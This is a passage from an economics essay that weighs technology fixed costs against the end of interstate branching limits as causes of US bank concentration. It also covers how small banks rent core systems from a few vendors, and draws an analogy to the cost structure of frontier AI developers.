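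When revenue doubles, a fixed cost falls by 50% per dollar of revenue. IT spending per dollar of revenue falls by less than 5%, about as fast as spending on pay or accountants. So large banks spend nearly as large a share of their revenue on IT as small banks do. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a computer system costs about the same whatever the bank's size. Large banks seem to buy or build much bigger systems.

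The IT category is incomplete, however. It covers outside data processing, telecommunications, and the software and internet banking costs that banks listed separately. The salaries of a bank's own programmers count as pay, and depreciation on its computers counts under premises and equipment. Banks also must list only items above a certain size, so about a third of "other expenses" remains unclassified. Some of large banks' apparent saving on IT could be an accounting effect. If small banks hire outside firms for work that large banks give to their own staff, IT spending will look lower at large banks and pay will look higher. Kovner and colleagues suspect a similar effect in legal fees.

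IT could also be responsible for part of the saving on pay. If a large bank's software does work that clerks do at a small bank, the benefit appears as lower pay per dollar of revenue, and the software appears as a cost. If technology explained the entire saving on pay, IT would account for about 63% of the total saving instead of 5%. The filings can't show where the true share lies between these figures. Pay could fall relative to revenue for other reasons, for example because arranging a $10 million loan takes an employee much less than a hundred times as long as arranging a $100,000 loan. Kovner and colleagues also suggest that highly paid bankers and traders at large banks bring in enough extra revenue to outweigh their salaries.

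Some benefits of technology don't appear in running costs. In the Kansas City Fed's *How Banks' Technology Spending Affects Performance* (2026), Thomas Désiré and Jordan Pandolfo estimate that when a bank raises IT from 20% to 40% of its spending, its return on equity rises from 8.2% to 9.1%, its yearly income from a typical deposit account rises from $184 to as much as $194, and its loan default rate falls from 0.29% to 0.22%. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because banks that were about to do well may have chosen to invest more. Fewer defaults would not count as a saving in Kovner and colleagues' data, which leave out loan losses. Désiré and Pandolfo add that most small banks can't afford the upfront cost of such technology and have to rely on outside providers.

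### The growth of fixed costs

In a second paper, *Fixed Costs in the U.S. Banking System*, Désiré and Pandolfo (2026) estimate that fixed costs rose from 37% of banks' noninterest expense in 1995 to 62% in 2026. Marginal and average operating costs fell over the same period. The trends appear across the industry but are strongest at large banks.

Banks' financial statements don't separate fixed costs from marginal ones, so economists have to infer the split from how costs change with output. Often they estimate the marginal cost of a loan from a cost function, multiply it by the number of loans, and treat the remaining cost as fixed. The estimate depends on the form of the cost function and on the time horizon, since a lease or a salary is fixed this month but not over ten years.

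The fixed share of costs can rise without banks spending more on fixed costs. If a bank has $37 of fixed costs and $63 of other costs, and only the other costs fall, to about $23, the fixed share rises from 37% to 62%. Banks could also have spent more on systems in order to lower their marginal costs.

Kovner and colleagues found smaller savings from size than the 62% figure would suggest, most likely because banks choose their fixed costs. If 62% of costs were fixed and the rest grew in step with output, 10% more output would add only 3.8% to costs. With all controls, Kovner and colleagues estimate that 10% more assets adds about 9%. A bank that gains a few thousand customers can serve them with its existing systems at little extra cost. But a bank ten times its size has usually built much larger systems, so its fixed costs are higher too and its average cost is only slightly lower.

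Banks would behave this way if their technology were an endogenous sunk cost of the kind Sutton described. A large bank would then use much of its advantage to pay for better products, so comparing running costs would understate how hard it is for small banks to compete. Désiré and Pandolfo's model treats fixed costs as a choice, but this doesn't establish that banks compete exactly as Sutton's firms do.

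Between 1995 and 2026, loan spreads fell while the estimated markup on loans rose by 21 percentage points. A loan spread is the gap between the interest a bank charges and a benchmark such as its own cost of funds, while the markup compares the price of a loan with its marginal cost. Both changes can happen if marginal cost falls faster than the spread. A bank that earns a spread of $3.00 on each $100 it lends, at a marginal cost of $2.40, has a markup of 25%. If the spread falls to $2.19 and marginal cost to $1.50, the markup rises to 46%. Borrowers pay less, and the bank has 69 cents left for fixed costs and profit instead of 60. A higher markup can therefore reflect higher fixed costs, greater market power or both, and doesn't by itself show that banks became more profitable.

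In Désiré and Pandolfo's model, more competition increases the supply of credit but makes lending less efficient and leads banks to take more risk. Lending may become less efficient because each bank has fewer loans over which to spread the cost of better systems, and so invests less in them. Banks may take more risk because they expect lower profits and so have less to lose by failing.

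## How much of bank concentration technology explains

Large banks probably have somewhat lower costs than small ones, though it is unclear how much of the difference comes from IT. Even a large cost advantage wouldn't show that technology concentrated American banking. Technology would also have to explain why so many banks merged when they did, and why the biggest grew so much faster after 1994 than before.

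### The case for technology

Many people in finance thought at the time that technology was behind the mergers. *Fundamental causes of consolidation*, a chapter of a 2001 Bank for International Settlements (BIS) report for the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries, draws on interviews with 45 bankers and other experts. Asked about mergers between similar firms in the same country, 36 of them called economies of scale "very important". Several said that only very large organisations could afford the investments the latest technology required. More than 60% called better information and communications technology very important in driving such mergers, while only a little over a third gave deregulation the same rating.

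The chapter applies this reasoning mainly to services for corporate clients, which need expensive systems but earn thin margins because the clients keep demanding more for less. It suggests the same may be true of credit cards.

Interviews can only show what bankers believed or were willing to say, and the chapter warns that researchers cannot observe the real motives for a merger. It adds that studies of costs before and after mergers generally found no gain in efficiency, and that research gave little support to economies of scale as a motive for the very largest firms. That last finding now looks weaker, since studies using newer methods do find economies of scale at giant banks.

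The US Department of Commerce published a similar forecast. Cooke (1997), in *Structural Change in the U.S. Banking Industry*, expected banks to keep merging for another five to ten years, partly because "less IT-intensive banks" would fail to keep pace with innovative ones. Many banks could not afford the equipment and training they needed to compete, and saw merging as the way to survive. Cooke cites an estimate that as few as 5,000 banks might be left by then. The number did fall to about 5,000, but it took about twice as long. Siems, Scott and Covington, in *Adapting to the Digital Age*, count 5,112 commercial bank charters in 2016.

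Cooke predicted that technology would play a bigger role in bank concentration than it had in the past. The number of banks had already fallen by almost a third between 1980 and 1995. Cooke attributed some of this decline to competition from nonbank firms, which cheaper information had helped to create, but more of it to the gradual relaxation of limits on interstate banking.

### What banks spent on IT

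American banks and other deposit-taking institutions invested $104 million in IT equipment in 1960 and $10 billion in 1994, by Cooke's figures. IT spending has kept growing since. The Kansas City Fed reports that IT and marketing rose from 4% of banks' combined spending on labour, premises, IT and marketing in 2004 to 19% in 2025. IT's share of all running costs is lower than these percentages because the combined total excludes other costs.

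In *The Anatomy of Banks' IT Investments*, Modi, Pierri and colleagues (2022) try to isolate IT spending by searching banks' regulatory filings for expenses described with words such as "software" or "internet", extending the method of Kovner and colleagues. By this measure, IT spending grew sixfold between 2001 and 2021, doubling in the first decade and tripling in the second. Banks' assets grew a little more than threefold over the same period.

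Until about 2010, large and small banks devoted similar shares of their expenses to IT. After that, the largest tenth devoted a larger share than the rest. In the last five years of the data, these banks maintained or increased their IT spending relative to other costs, while the average fell in every other size group. Modi and colleagues suggest that a new kind of economy of scale emerged, perhaps because large banks can gather more data about their customers and earn more from it.

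This measure has the same gaps as Kovner and colleagues' IT category. Only about 5% of banks listed any IT expense in 2001, compared with an average of 15% after 2010, so some of the growth could come from changes in reporting. Modi and colleagues reply that other expenses in the same part of the filings declined in much the same way at large and small banks.

A second dataset shows the same pattern. *Investing in Lending Technology* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses IT budgets that a marketing company collected from 1,450 banks between 2010 and 2019. Spending rose steadily at large banks and hardly at all at the smallest. The sample covers fewer than one in ten banks with assets below $100 million, and Modi and colleagues warn that the company appears to have estimated most of its recent figures. Still, the two datasets have different faults, so their agreement is some evidence that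 the pattern is real.

Large banks seem to have raised their technology spending partly in response to new rivals. Modi and colleagues find that banks more exposed to online mortgage lenders between 2010 and 2015 later spent more on IT, and that the relationship was strongest at large banks. These lenders might have chosen places where customers already liked technology. The researchers therefore also use Michigan's unusually high share of online lending, which is mainly due to the biggest online lender, Rocket Mortgage, having its headquarters there, and they find the same result. A study by He and colleagues looked at seven states that admitted the online lender Lending Club after 2010 and found that banks there increased their software spending by around 7%, with most of the response coming from large banks.

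Figures for bank concentration leave out online lenders, whose share of American mortgage lending rose from 3% in 2010 to 15% in 2021. The same technology that may have helped large banks compete against small ones also let companies without a banking licence compete with both.

### Which small banks get bought

If IT costs were driving small banks out of the industry, technology spending should help predict which ones disappear. Jiang, Scott and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Community bank consolidation and the role of technology investment* for the 2010s, when the number of community banks fell by almost a third. They found that banks that invested more in technology were more likely to be bought.

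*How Technology Investment Drives Community Bank Consolidation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, estimates how the ratio of a bank's data processing costs to its total assets affected its chance of being bought in the following year. Small banks rent most of their technology, so these costs are largely fees to outside providers. The estimate covers banks with less than $10 billion of assets and adjusts for each bank's size, profits, capital, risk, efficiency, ownership and local economy.

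Each 1% increase in technology investment reportedly raised a bank's chance of being bought by 0.2%, from a baseline of 3.6% a year. The 0.2% could be a relative change or a change in percentage points. If it is relative, a bank that spent 50% more would have a chance of about 3.9%, which is a small increase. If it is in percentage points, spending just 10% more would raise the chance to 5.6%, which would be surprisingly large.

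A bank that spends heavily on technology may differ from its neighbours in other ways that attract buyers. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues pair each high-spending bank with a low-spending one of the same category in the same state and year, with broadly similar finances. They also use two instrumental variables, the share of older people in a bank's county and the local availability of broadband. These are outside factors that shift technology spending but should not otherwise affect the chance of a takeover. Both methods gave the same answer as the simpler comparison.

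The instruments are open to doubt because a buyer may care directly about how old a county's population is or how well connected its businesses are. Jiang and colleagues adjust for local conditions, but they also find that buyers prefer banks in larger and richer counties, so location matters to buyers. *The Anatomy of Banks' IT Investments* (Modi, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study of IT spending, confirms that banks in older counties spend less on IT but detects no significant role for broadband. Because it also covers large banks and measures IT differently, this result doesn't refute the use of broadband as an instrument, but it doesn't support it either.

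Cooke expected banks that fell behind in technology to disappear, but in this study the banks that spent more on technology were more likely to be bought. Jiang and colleagues explain this by economies of scale. A small bank may pay for technology that it cannot use fully, and a buyer can spread the cost over more customers. They find that buyers became more efficient in the second and third years after a merger, compared with similar banks that did not merge. A buyer may also see high technology fees as a cost it can cut by moving the customers onto its own system. Fixed costs encourage mergers under both explanations, but under the second, high technology spending is a sign of waste rather than progress.

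Siems and colleagues found a different pattern in a 2021 survey of community banks. Among banks that used a lot of technology, 18% had offered to buy another bank in the previous year, compared with 12% of all banks. Technology use was not associated with receiving an offer. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse, that technology investment predicted which banks were bought but not which banks did the buying. Both findings could be true, because a bank can spend a lot on technology and use little of it, and many offers don't lead to a purchase. But it remains unclear whether technology makes a small bank more likely to buy or to be bought.

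In the same survey, 90% of community bankers who had made an offer gave economies of scale as an important reason, as did 67% of those who had considered selling. But technology is only one source of these economies. Neither study can explain the rise of the four giants, because both concern small banks and most of that rise came earlier.

### The end of the branching limits

The main rival explanation is that the law changed. The McFadden Act of 1927 had left the rules on branching to the states, which relaxed them at different speeds from the 1970s onwards. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 then set uniform national rules, but barred any interstate merger that would give a bank more than 10% of the nation's deposits.

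The largest banks used this freedom much more than the rest. According to Corbae and colleagues, the average top-four bank went from having branches in 4 states to having them in 35. The average for all other banks was still only 1.4 in 2023.

Their merger model shows how much concentration the change in the law could produce by itself. One dominant bank represents the top four, and many identical small banks represent the rest. Each year the dominant bank can offer to buy some of the small ones. The remaining banks then compete for borrowers with each other and with nonbank lenders. Some loans then go bad, and some banks close. Corbae and colleagues represent the old law by making mergers infinitely expensive. They represent the new law by allowing mergers until the dominant bank has 40% of deposits (10% for each of the top four) and adding a regulatory cost that rises steeply as it buys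 more banks.

In the model, changing only this rule raises the top four's share of deposits from 13.9% to an average of 35.6% over the following years, and to 42.3% in the long run. The actual share averaged 14.4% in 1984–1993 and 44.8% in the 2010s. Bank technology does not improve in this version of the model, so the legal change is enough to produce nearly the whole rise.

Corbae and colleagues set the regulatory cost of mergers so that their model would reach the actual top-four share by the end of the transition, so the close match at that point is no evidence for the model. The path in the years before is a fairer test because they did not fit the model to it. The model follows the data reasonably well over those years, though with more mergers (2.6% of banks a year, against 1.8% in reality).

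The counterfactual, in which Congress never passes the Riegle-Neal Act, has a similar weakness. The dominant bank in the model can gain deposits only by buying other banks, so forbidding mergers necessarily keeps its share near 14%. A real bank with much better technology might instead have attracted customers from its rivals, and the model cannot be used to estimate how many.

The model also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of economies of scale, because its main counterfactuals vary the size of banks' fixed costs but never remove them. Market power gives banks in the model another reason to merge. After the mergers, the dominant bank restricts lending, and the interest rate on loans rises from 4.73% to 4.89%. Banks might therefore have merged on a large scale even if computers had cost nothing.

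Corbae and colleagues' cost estimates give a better idea of how much technology could have contributed to concentration. The estimates are of each group's running costs per $100 of loans, after deducting fee income from the variable costs.

| | Top four, 1984–1993 | Other banks, 1984–1993 | Top four, 2011–2019 | Other banks, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $0.90 | $0.85 | $0.60 | $0.56 |
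| Variable costs, less fees | $1.16 | $1.89 | $0.92 | $1.45 |
| Total | about $2.05 | $2.74 | about $1.53 | $2.01 |

The top four banks' total costs were about a quarter lower than other banks' both before the law changed and two decades later, while their share of deposits roughly tripled. A constant cost advantage cannot by itself explain why their share rose when it did, although large banks may have been unable to exploit it until the law changed. The advantage also came entirely from variable costs and fees. The top four spent slightly more than other banks on fixed costs per dollar lent, but one would expect them to spend less if they owed their position to spreading a given fixed cost over more lending. The estimates can't rule out, however, that their systems lowered their variable costs.

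### Failures and rescues

Some banks sold because they were in trouble. Many American banks failed during the 1980s, with a peak of 221 in 1988, after losses on oil, property, junk bonds and loans to developing countries. Government agencies gave financial help to healthy banks that took over failing ones. These takeovers left fewer, larger banks for reasons that had little to do with the price of computers.

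Even so, failures account for only a minority of the lost banks. According to Corbae and colleagues, 0.76% of banks failed each year between 1984 and 1993, while 1.27% disappeared in mergers. In the 2010s, the annual rates were 0.29% for failures and 2.89% for mergers. The merger rate rose without an increase in the number of mergers, because far fewer banks were left by then.

A few rescues mattered much more to the top four than these averages suggest. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over the operations of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy the severely troubled Wachovia. Part of the rise in the top-four share before 2010 therefore resulted from the financial crisis, although technology may have made it easier for the buyers to absorb such large banks.

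The G10 chapter reports that banking crises also sped up consolidation in Japan and Scandinavia, and that the Japanese government used public money to support it. If technology were the main cause of consolidation, one might expect banks with access to similar computers to have merged at similar times.

A better check would be to look at a country that adopted the same technology but had never restricted branching. Cooke mentions that Canada and Germany, which regulated their banks less, had fewer banks than the United States and smaller differences in size between them. This suggests that American law had created an unusually large number of small banks, many of which were likely to merge once the law changed. But the comparison is brief, and countries differ in too many other ways for it to be conclusive.

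### The order of events

If IT caused the concentration, large banks should have gained their technological advantage before or while their share of deposits rose. The record since 1980 looks like this:

| Period | Limits on interstate banking | IT at large and small banks | Top-four share of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s to 1993 | States relax them gradually | Large banks' spending grows much faster | Stable, below 15% |
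| 1994 to 2010 | Congress removes most of them | Similar shares of expenses, at least from 2001 | Rises to over 40% |
| 2011 to 2019 | 10% limit on mergers remains | Largest banks pull ahead | Levels off |

The timing of concentration is the opposite of what a simple technological explanation would predict. The top-four share rose mostly between 1994 and the financial crisis, when large and small banks were spending similar shares of their budgets on IT. It levelled off just as large banks began to spend proportionally more.

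One weakness in this argument is that equal shares can be very different dollar amounts. Even before 1994, the average top-four bank had about 400 times the deposits of the average smaller bank. Large banks could therefore have had a technological advantage in the 2000s that was not yet visible in this measure.

The levelling off is ambiguous too. By 2010 the top four held about 40% of deposits, the share they would have if each were at the legal limit for mergers. A bank near the limit can grow only by attracting customers, so the law may have stopped a trend that technology would have continued. But the limit does not stop customers from switching banks, and the top four's growing lead in IT spending did not attract enough deposits to keep their share rising. Mobile banking also helped some mid-sized banks gain ground in those years.

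Defenders of the technological explanation can also point to earlier inventions. The number of cash machines rose from 18,500 in 1980 to 109,080 in 1994. Payments through the automated clearinghouse, an electronic system that handles wages and regular bills, rose from 227 million in 1980 to over 2.7 billion in 1995. The cost of an electronic payment fell from 9 cents to 1 cent between 1979 and 1994, while the cost of processing a cheque rose. Credit scoring, which uses borrowers' records to estimate how likely they are to repay, let banks sell standard loans to people they had never met. Shared computer networks gave every branch immediate access to the same accounts, which made a bank with branches in 35 states much easier to run.

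Large banks seem to have led in this earlier technology. Cooke cites an estimate that spending on systems grew by more than 20% a year at large banks between 1980 and 1988, and by less than 7% at small banks. At those rates, large banks' spending would have more than quadrupled in eight years, while small banks' would have risen by about 70%. By Cooke's own measure, the 45 largest banks overtook small banks in spending relative to assets in 1983 and widened their lead for most of the following decade. The measure is crude because it also includes taxes and the costs of foreclosures, but it makes it hard to argue that the gap in technology opened only after 2010.

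These figures, however, pose a different problem for the technological explanation. Large banks increased their IT spending very quickly in the 1980s, but the top-four share hardly moved and began to climb steeply only when Congress allowed nationwide branching. The spending had not produced much measurable benefit by then either. Cooke finds little or no average growth in assets per employee at either the largest or the smallest banks between 1979 and 1994, though the comparison is less reliable because banks moved between size groups. The investments may have needed time, or a national market, before they paid off.

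Technology may also have helped change the law. Cooke finds it unsurprising that states began to relax their limits when investment in IT was accelerating, because networks had made it practical to run banks across long distances. The G10 chapter says that deregulation was often a response to new technology and financial crises, and that some reforms only ratified what firms were already doing. Part of deregulation's effect may therefore be due to technology. Neither source estimates how large that part is, and politics could still have delayed for decades the legal changes that technology encouraged.

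### How far the premise survives

The end of the branching limits explains the timing of the rise in the largest banks' share much better than IT's fixed costs do, and the rescues of 2008 added to that rise. It is therefore too strong to say that banking concentrated because of those fixed costs. Technology probably made large national banks easier to run and gave banks one more reason to merge, so it may well have enlarged the merger wave. No study here estimates by how much.

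The premise better explains what has happened to small banks since 2010. The spending gap was widening, community bankers overwhelmingly cited scale as a reason to merge, and takeovers were related to technology costs, though the direction of the relationship is disputed. The Kansas City Fed's economists also think the upfront cost of new systems may add to the pressure on smaller banks to merge. But while these mergers left fewer small banks, the top-four share stayed roughly level. They are evidence that fixed costs can reduce the number of small firms, but not that fixed costs concentrate the market in a few very large ones.

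Lifting the limits on bank branching was probably the largest single cause of the rise in bank concentration from 15% to 40%. Frontier AI never had equivalent limits, so it has no backlog of mergers for a change in the law to permit. If fixed costs do favour large AI developers, no comparable restriction has been holding that effect back.

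## How small banks rent their technology

Thousands of American banks are too small to write their own software for accounts, payments and mobile banking, and they survive because they can rent it. In surveys by state bank supervisors between 2019 and 2022, more than 99% of respondents bought at least some of their technology from outside, typically from core providers, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

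The blog also says that nearly all community banks use Fiserv, FIS or Jack Henry as their core provider. That is probably an overstatement. Nearly all small banks do rent, but a fair number rent from other vendors. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* cites a 2022 American Bankers Association survey in which Fiserv served 42% of banks, Jack Henry 21% and FIS 9%, a total of 72%. Three smaller vendors served another 13%.

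### What a core provider sells

A core system records every account, processes deposits, withdrawals and loan payments, and keeps the bank's own books. Vendors also sell mobile apps, card processing, fraud detection and connections to payment networks. Over 900 of the roughly 4,300 American banks with up to $55 billion of assets use one of Jack Henry's three core systems, according to the company's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). These clients average $1.42 billion of assets. Some much larger banks rent too. In 2019 FIS supplied 78 banks that each had more than $10 billion of assets.

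Many banks get nearly the same product. Koont (2023), in *The Digital Banking Revolution*, found more than 800 banking apps whose descriptions began with the same words, apart from the names.

A bank can license Jack Henry's software and run it on its own computers, paying about 20% of the licence fee each year for support. Or Jack Henry can run the system in its data centres, usually under a six-year contract with a fee for each account and a guaranteed minimum payment. The minimum is a fixed cost, while the fee per account is a marginal one. Fiserv's contracts are similar, but its price per unit sometimes falls as volume rises, which favours larger clients. Some charges may not depend on size. A few community banks told the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that installing a new service could cost them as much as it costs larger banks.

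### Sharing a $50 million system

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core system costs $50 million a year to develop and maintain, and that processing costs another $5 per account. A bank with 20,000 accounts that built its own system would pay $50.1 million a year. A vendor with 500 such banks as clients has 10 million accounts, so its cost is $10 per account. If it charges $12.50 per account, each bank pays $250,000 a year. Of this, $100,000 covers processing, $100,000 is the bank's share of the system, and $50,000 is the vendor's profit.

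| Accounts at the bank | Cost per account if it builds | Cost per account if it rents |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $2,505.00 | $12.50 |
| 1 million | $55.00 | $12.50 |
| 10 million | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 50 million | $6.00 | $12.50 |

Building becomes cheaper than renting at about 6.7 million accounts, unless the vendor offers a discount. Renting still leaves the small bank at a disadvantage, but it cuts the cost gap with the largest bank in the table from about $2,500 per account to $6.50.

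In the example, the vendor's price is 2.5 times its marginal cost. Two thirds of the difference pays for the system, and the rest is profit. Jack Henry's actual figures are similar. In the year to June 2026, its core business had revenue of $768 million, 2.5 times the direct cost of $305 million. (Direct cost only roughly approximates marginal cost, because it includes staff whom the company would employ with or without one more account.) Across all its businesses, the company kept 25% of revenue after operating expenses, compared with 20% in the example. It also spent about $360 million on developing software, or roughly $50,000 for each of its 7,200 clients.

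Renting turns most of a large fixed cost into a marginal one. This may help explain why Kovner and colleagues found that large banks spend nearly as large a share of revenue on IT as small banks do. Large banks may build bigger systems, but small banks avoid paying for a whole system. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, investing in technology would bring no economies of scale if every community bank could rent the same technology on the same terms.

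The vendor now pays the fixed cost and needs many clients to recover it. Concentration therefore moves from banks to their suppliers. The survey shares imply an HHI of at least 2,350 for core providers, counting each client bank equally. That is about twice the 2019 figure for banking in New York.

### Why banks rarely leave

A bank that changes its core provider has to transfer every customer's records, test the new system and retrain its staff. It may also owe a fee for ending the contract early. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, collected community banks' complaints about these contracts. Its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) lists charges for access to the bank's own data, bundles with services the bank doesn't need, and confidentiality clauses that stop banks from comparing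 prices. According to PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes*, the bankers' association told the OCC that some banks had waited 12 to 18 months for basic data.

Few banks switch core providers. In the 2022 survey, 61% had used the same one for more than ten years. In a market of about 8,700 banks and credit unions, Jack Henry (2026) reported winning 17 core clients from competitors between January and March, its best result for that quarter in seven years.

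Many banks are dissatisfied with their vendors, so satisfaction does not fully explain their loyalty. Among clients of the three largest vendors, 46% were dissatisfied, compared with 27% of those using smaller vendors. The smallest banks were the most content. About 40% of banks with less than $500 million of assets were dissatisfied or neutral, compared with nearly 80% of those with more than $5 billion. This may be because the smallest banks want little beyond the standard product, while larger banks have plans that a vendor can delay.

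Banks have some bargaining power when a contract ends. Jack Henry warns investors that some clients have renewed at lower prices, and banks told the OCC that a rival vendor will sometimes help pay the termination fee. But with six-year contracts, banks don't get this chance often.

### What small banks give up

A bank that rents has little control over what its technology can do. Some contracts give the vendor sole ownership of any software or improvement connected with the core system, even if the bank asked for it. The bank must also wait for the vendor to connect it to anything new. In April 2024, about half of the firms certified to link banks to FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, were core providers, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *The Role of Core Banking Services Providers in Facilitating Instant Payments*. MX Technologies, which sells digital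 tools to banks, told the OCC that connecting such tools to a core system can take more than a year.

The Kansas City Fed economists think technology may add to the pressure on small banks to merge, partly because of fees and limited customisation, though they don't estimate how much pressure it adds. This is plausible, because two banks that merge can drop one minimum payment and may reach a cheaper price tier. It also fits the finding by Jiang and colleagues that community banks with higher technology costs were somewhat more likely to be bought. But renting puts small banks at a disadvantage only to banks that can build good systems themselves. If small banks couldn't rent technology at all, far fewer of them would still exist.

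### Mobile banking and the growth of mid-sized banks

Large banks long had a branch near almost every customer, an advantage that small banks could not rent from a vendor. Mobile banking offered a substitute. To study its effects, Koont recorded by hand when each American commercial bank released its first app, tracing older versions that banks had since deleted. By 2019, 60% of banks had an app with at least five reviews.

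Simply comparing banks with and without apps would be misleading, because well-run banks may both launch apps early and grow faster. Koont therefore compares banks whose customers had similar coverage from AT&T and Verizon combined but different coverage from AT&T alone. AT&T was at first the only American carrier for the iPhone, after Verizon had turned Apple down, so banks whose customers had good AT&T coverage had more reason to launch an app, whether or not they were well run. Going from no AT&T coverage to full coverage made a bank 57% more likely to have an app in a given year.

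The coverage data come from 2015, after AT&T had lost its exclusive deal, so they are an imperfect record of who could use an iPhone in the early years. AT&T's areas were also younger, poorer and more urban than Verizon's, but the results held when Koont adjusted for these differences.

Banks with $10 billion to $100 billion of assets grew 3% to 4% faster than other banks after launching an app. Koont finds no such effect at larger or smaller banks. This may be because mid-sized banks had both fairly good apps and fairly good branches. Larger banks' apps had more features, and customers gave smaller banks' branches better reviews. Banks with apps also made mortgage loans in 86% more counties, although they didn't open branches in more counties and closed about 6% of the branches they had.

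To estimate the effect on the whole industry, Koont builds a model in which banks choose whether to have an app, where to lend and how many branches to keep. They then compete on interest rates for customers who value both apps and branches. Koont fits the model to the data and compares the actual industry with one in which neither banks nor their nonbank rivals have digital platforms.

| | Change due to digital platforms |
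|---|---|
| HHI of the national deposit market | 6.9% lower |
| Deposit share of banks above $100 billion | 1.7% lower |
| Banks serving the average county | 8.2% more |
| Branches of the average bank | 5.8% fewer |
| Benefit to customers | 26.6% higher |
| Total bank profits | Unchanged |

So a new technology can narrow an advantage based on branches, although the largest banks lost very little of their share. In the model, profits rise at mid-sized and large banks but fall at those with less than $10 billion of assets. The cost of adopting a platform may be part of the reason. Koont estimates it at $4 million for a bank with $10 billion of assets and $12.6 million for one with $100 billion, which is about a third as much per dollar of assets. But Koont assumed that costs rise more slowly than size, so this ratio isn't an independent finding.

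Most of the benefit went to wealthier customers, and some of the growth made banks more fragile. Digital platforms raised the uninsured share of deposits by 8.5%. Uninsured deposits are mostly the parts of accounts above the $250,000 federal insurance limit. Depositors can lose this money if the bank fails, so they tend to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, as they did in the bank failures of early 2023. Expected losses on each dollar lent to low-income borrowers also more than doubled in the model, perhaps because banks learn less about borrowers who no longer visit a branch.

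Okuda and Vasilyev (2026) study more than 8,000 banks around the world and find that the arrival of digital banks, which operate mostly online, narrows the margins of existing banks, mainly through competition for deposits. The effect is similar for banks of different sizes, so this technology doesn't seem to favour the largest banks either.

### Vendors as developers, banks as deployers

If AI developers are like core providers and deployers are like banks, we should expect a few suppliers and many users. A few developers would make most of the sales, but capability would not be concentrated, because thousands of firms could use much the same models. Those firms wouldn't all gain equally. In Koont's model, small banks' profits fell even though they could rent apps.

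In one respect, core providers are a better precedent for AI than banks. Much of the concentration in banking followed the end of the branching limits. Core providers never faced those limits, yet three of them came to serve most banks. Fixed costs probably contributed, as did takeovers, which may have had other motives. Jack Henry has made 36 acquisitions since mid-1999, and Fiserv bought Finxact, a promising new competitor, in 2022.

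The comparison is weaker on switching costs. A bank that leaves its core provider has to move all its records, because the provider holds them. A deployer that pays by the token can keep its records on its own systems and send the model only what each task requires. It can probably change developers more easily than a bank can change its core system, unless it has built its product around one model.

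Core providers also have little reason to keep their best software from banks, since they mostly don't compete with banks. An AI developer, by contrast, can use its best model in its own products or withhold it altogether. Core providers can move into banks' business too, though. In January 2024 Fiserv applied for a limited banking charter in Georgia so it could deal with card networks directly instead of through a sponsor bank.

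A small bank may not deal with an AI developer directly. The OCC includes AI among the essential services that community banks get from third parties, and much of that AI is likely to come in software the banks already rent. The core provider then deploys the AI, and the bank depends on both the provider and the developer. According to PYMNTS, First Seacoast Bank told the OCC that vendors sometimes add AI to their products without the bank's knowledge, which leaves the bank unable to judge the risk.

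## What frontier AI costs and who pays for it

Premise 4 of the argument from banking is that frontier AI has the same cost structure as bank technology, with a large cost before the first customer and a small cost for each additional customer. For years outsiders had to estimate developers' costs from leaks and chip prices. In 2026 several developers sold shares to the public or prepared to do so, and therefore had to publish their accounts. These accounts broadly support the premise. But an AI user costs far more to serve than a user of ordinary software, and developers have to pay most of the fixed cost again every year.

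### What a developer pays for

| Cost | Does it rise with the number of users? | Can the developer recover it on leaving the market? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | No | No |
| Experiments and failed runs | No | No |
| Researchers' pay | No | No, though future pay stops |
| Data and training environments | No | Partly, if another developer will buy them |
| Data centres and chips | In large steps | Partly, by selling them or renting them out |
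| Computing to serve users | Yes | No, but it stops when users leave, unless the capacity is under contract |

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before that, the developer spends money on small runs that test ideas, runs that fail, and models it never releases. Developers also need training environments for reinforcement learning, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic checks on the answers. The first four costs in the table are the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. They are also endogenous, because a developer chooses how much to spend in the hope of a better model.

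Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's finances, has broken down the spending of three developers.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Computing for research and training | $4,100m | $142m | $183m |
| Computing to serve users | $2,700m | $38m | $9m |
| Staff | $2,900m, including other costs | $48m | $72m |
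| Other | | $86m | $48m |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports.

Anthropic spent far more on research computing than MiniMax or Z.ai, but it had much more revenue to spread the cost over. It spent 91 cents on research computing for each dollar of revenue, against $2.68 at MiniMax and $6.78 at Z.ai. Large banks, by contrast, spend nearly as large a share of their revenue on IT as small ones do. Three AI companies at different stages of growth can't establish a general rule, but the gap between them is consistent with economies of scale.

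### What the final run leaves out

Estimates of what a model "cost to train" usually cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much computing the final runs of each company's released models needed, priced it at the going rental rate for chips, and compared the result with the company's spending on research computing. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of models it released.

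The margins of error are wide. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Still, final training runs made up less than half of the spending at all three companies.

An analyst who counts only the final training run as the fixed cost will therefore expect too many competitors. If the true fixed cost is $5 billion and the analyst uses $500 million, the square-root formula gives about three times as many firms as it should. However, followers may be able to skip some of the experiments, so they may not need to spend as much on research as the leader did.

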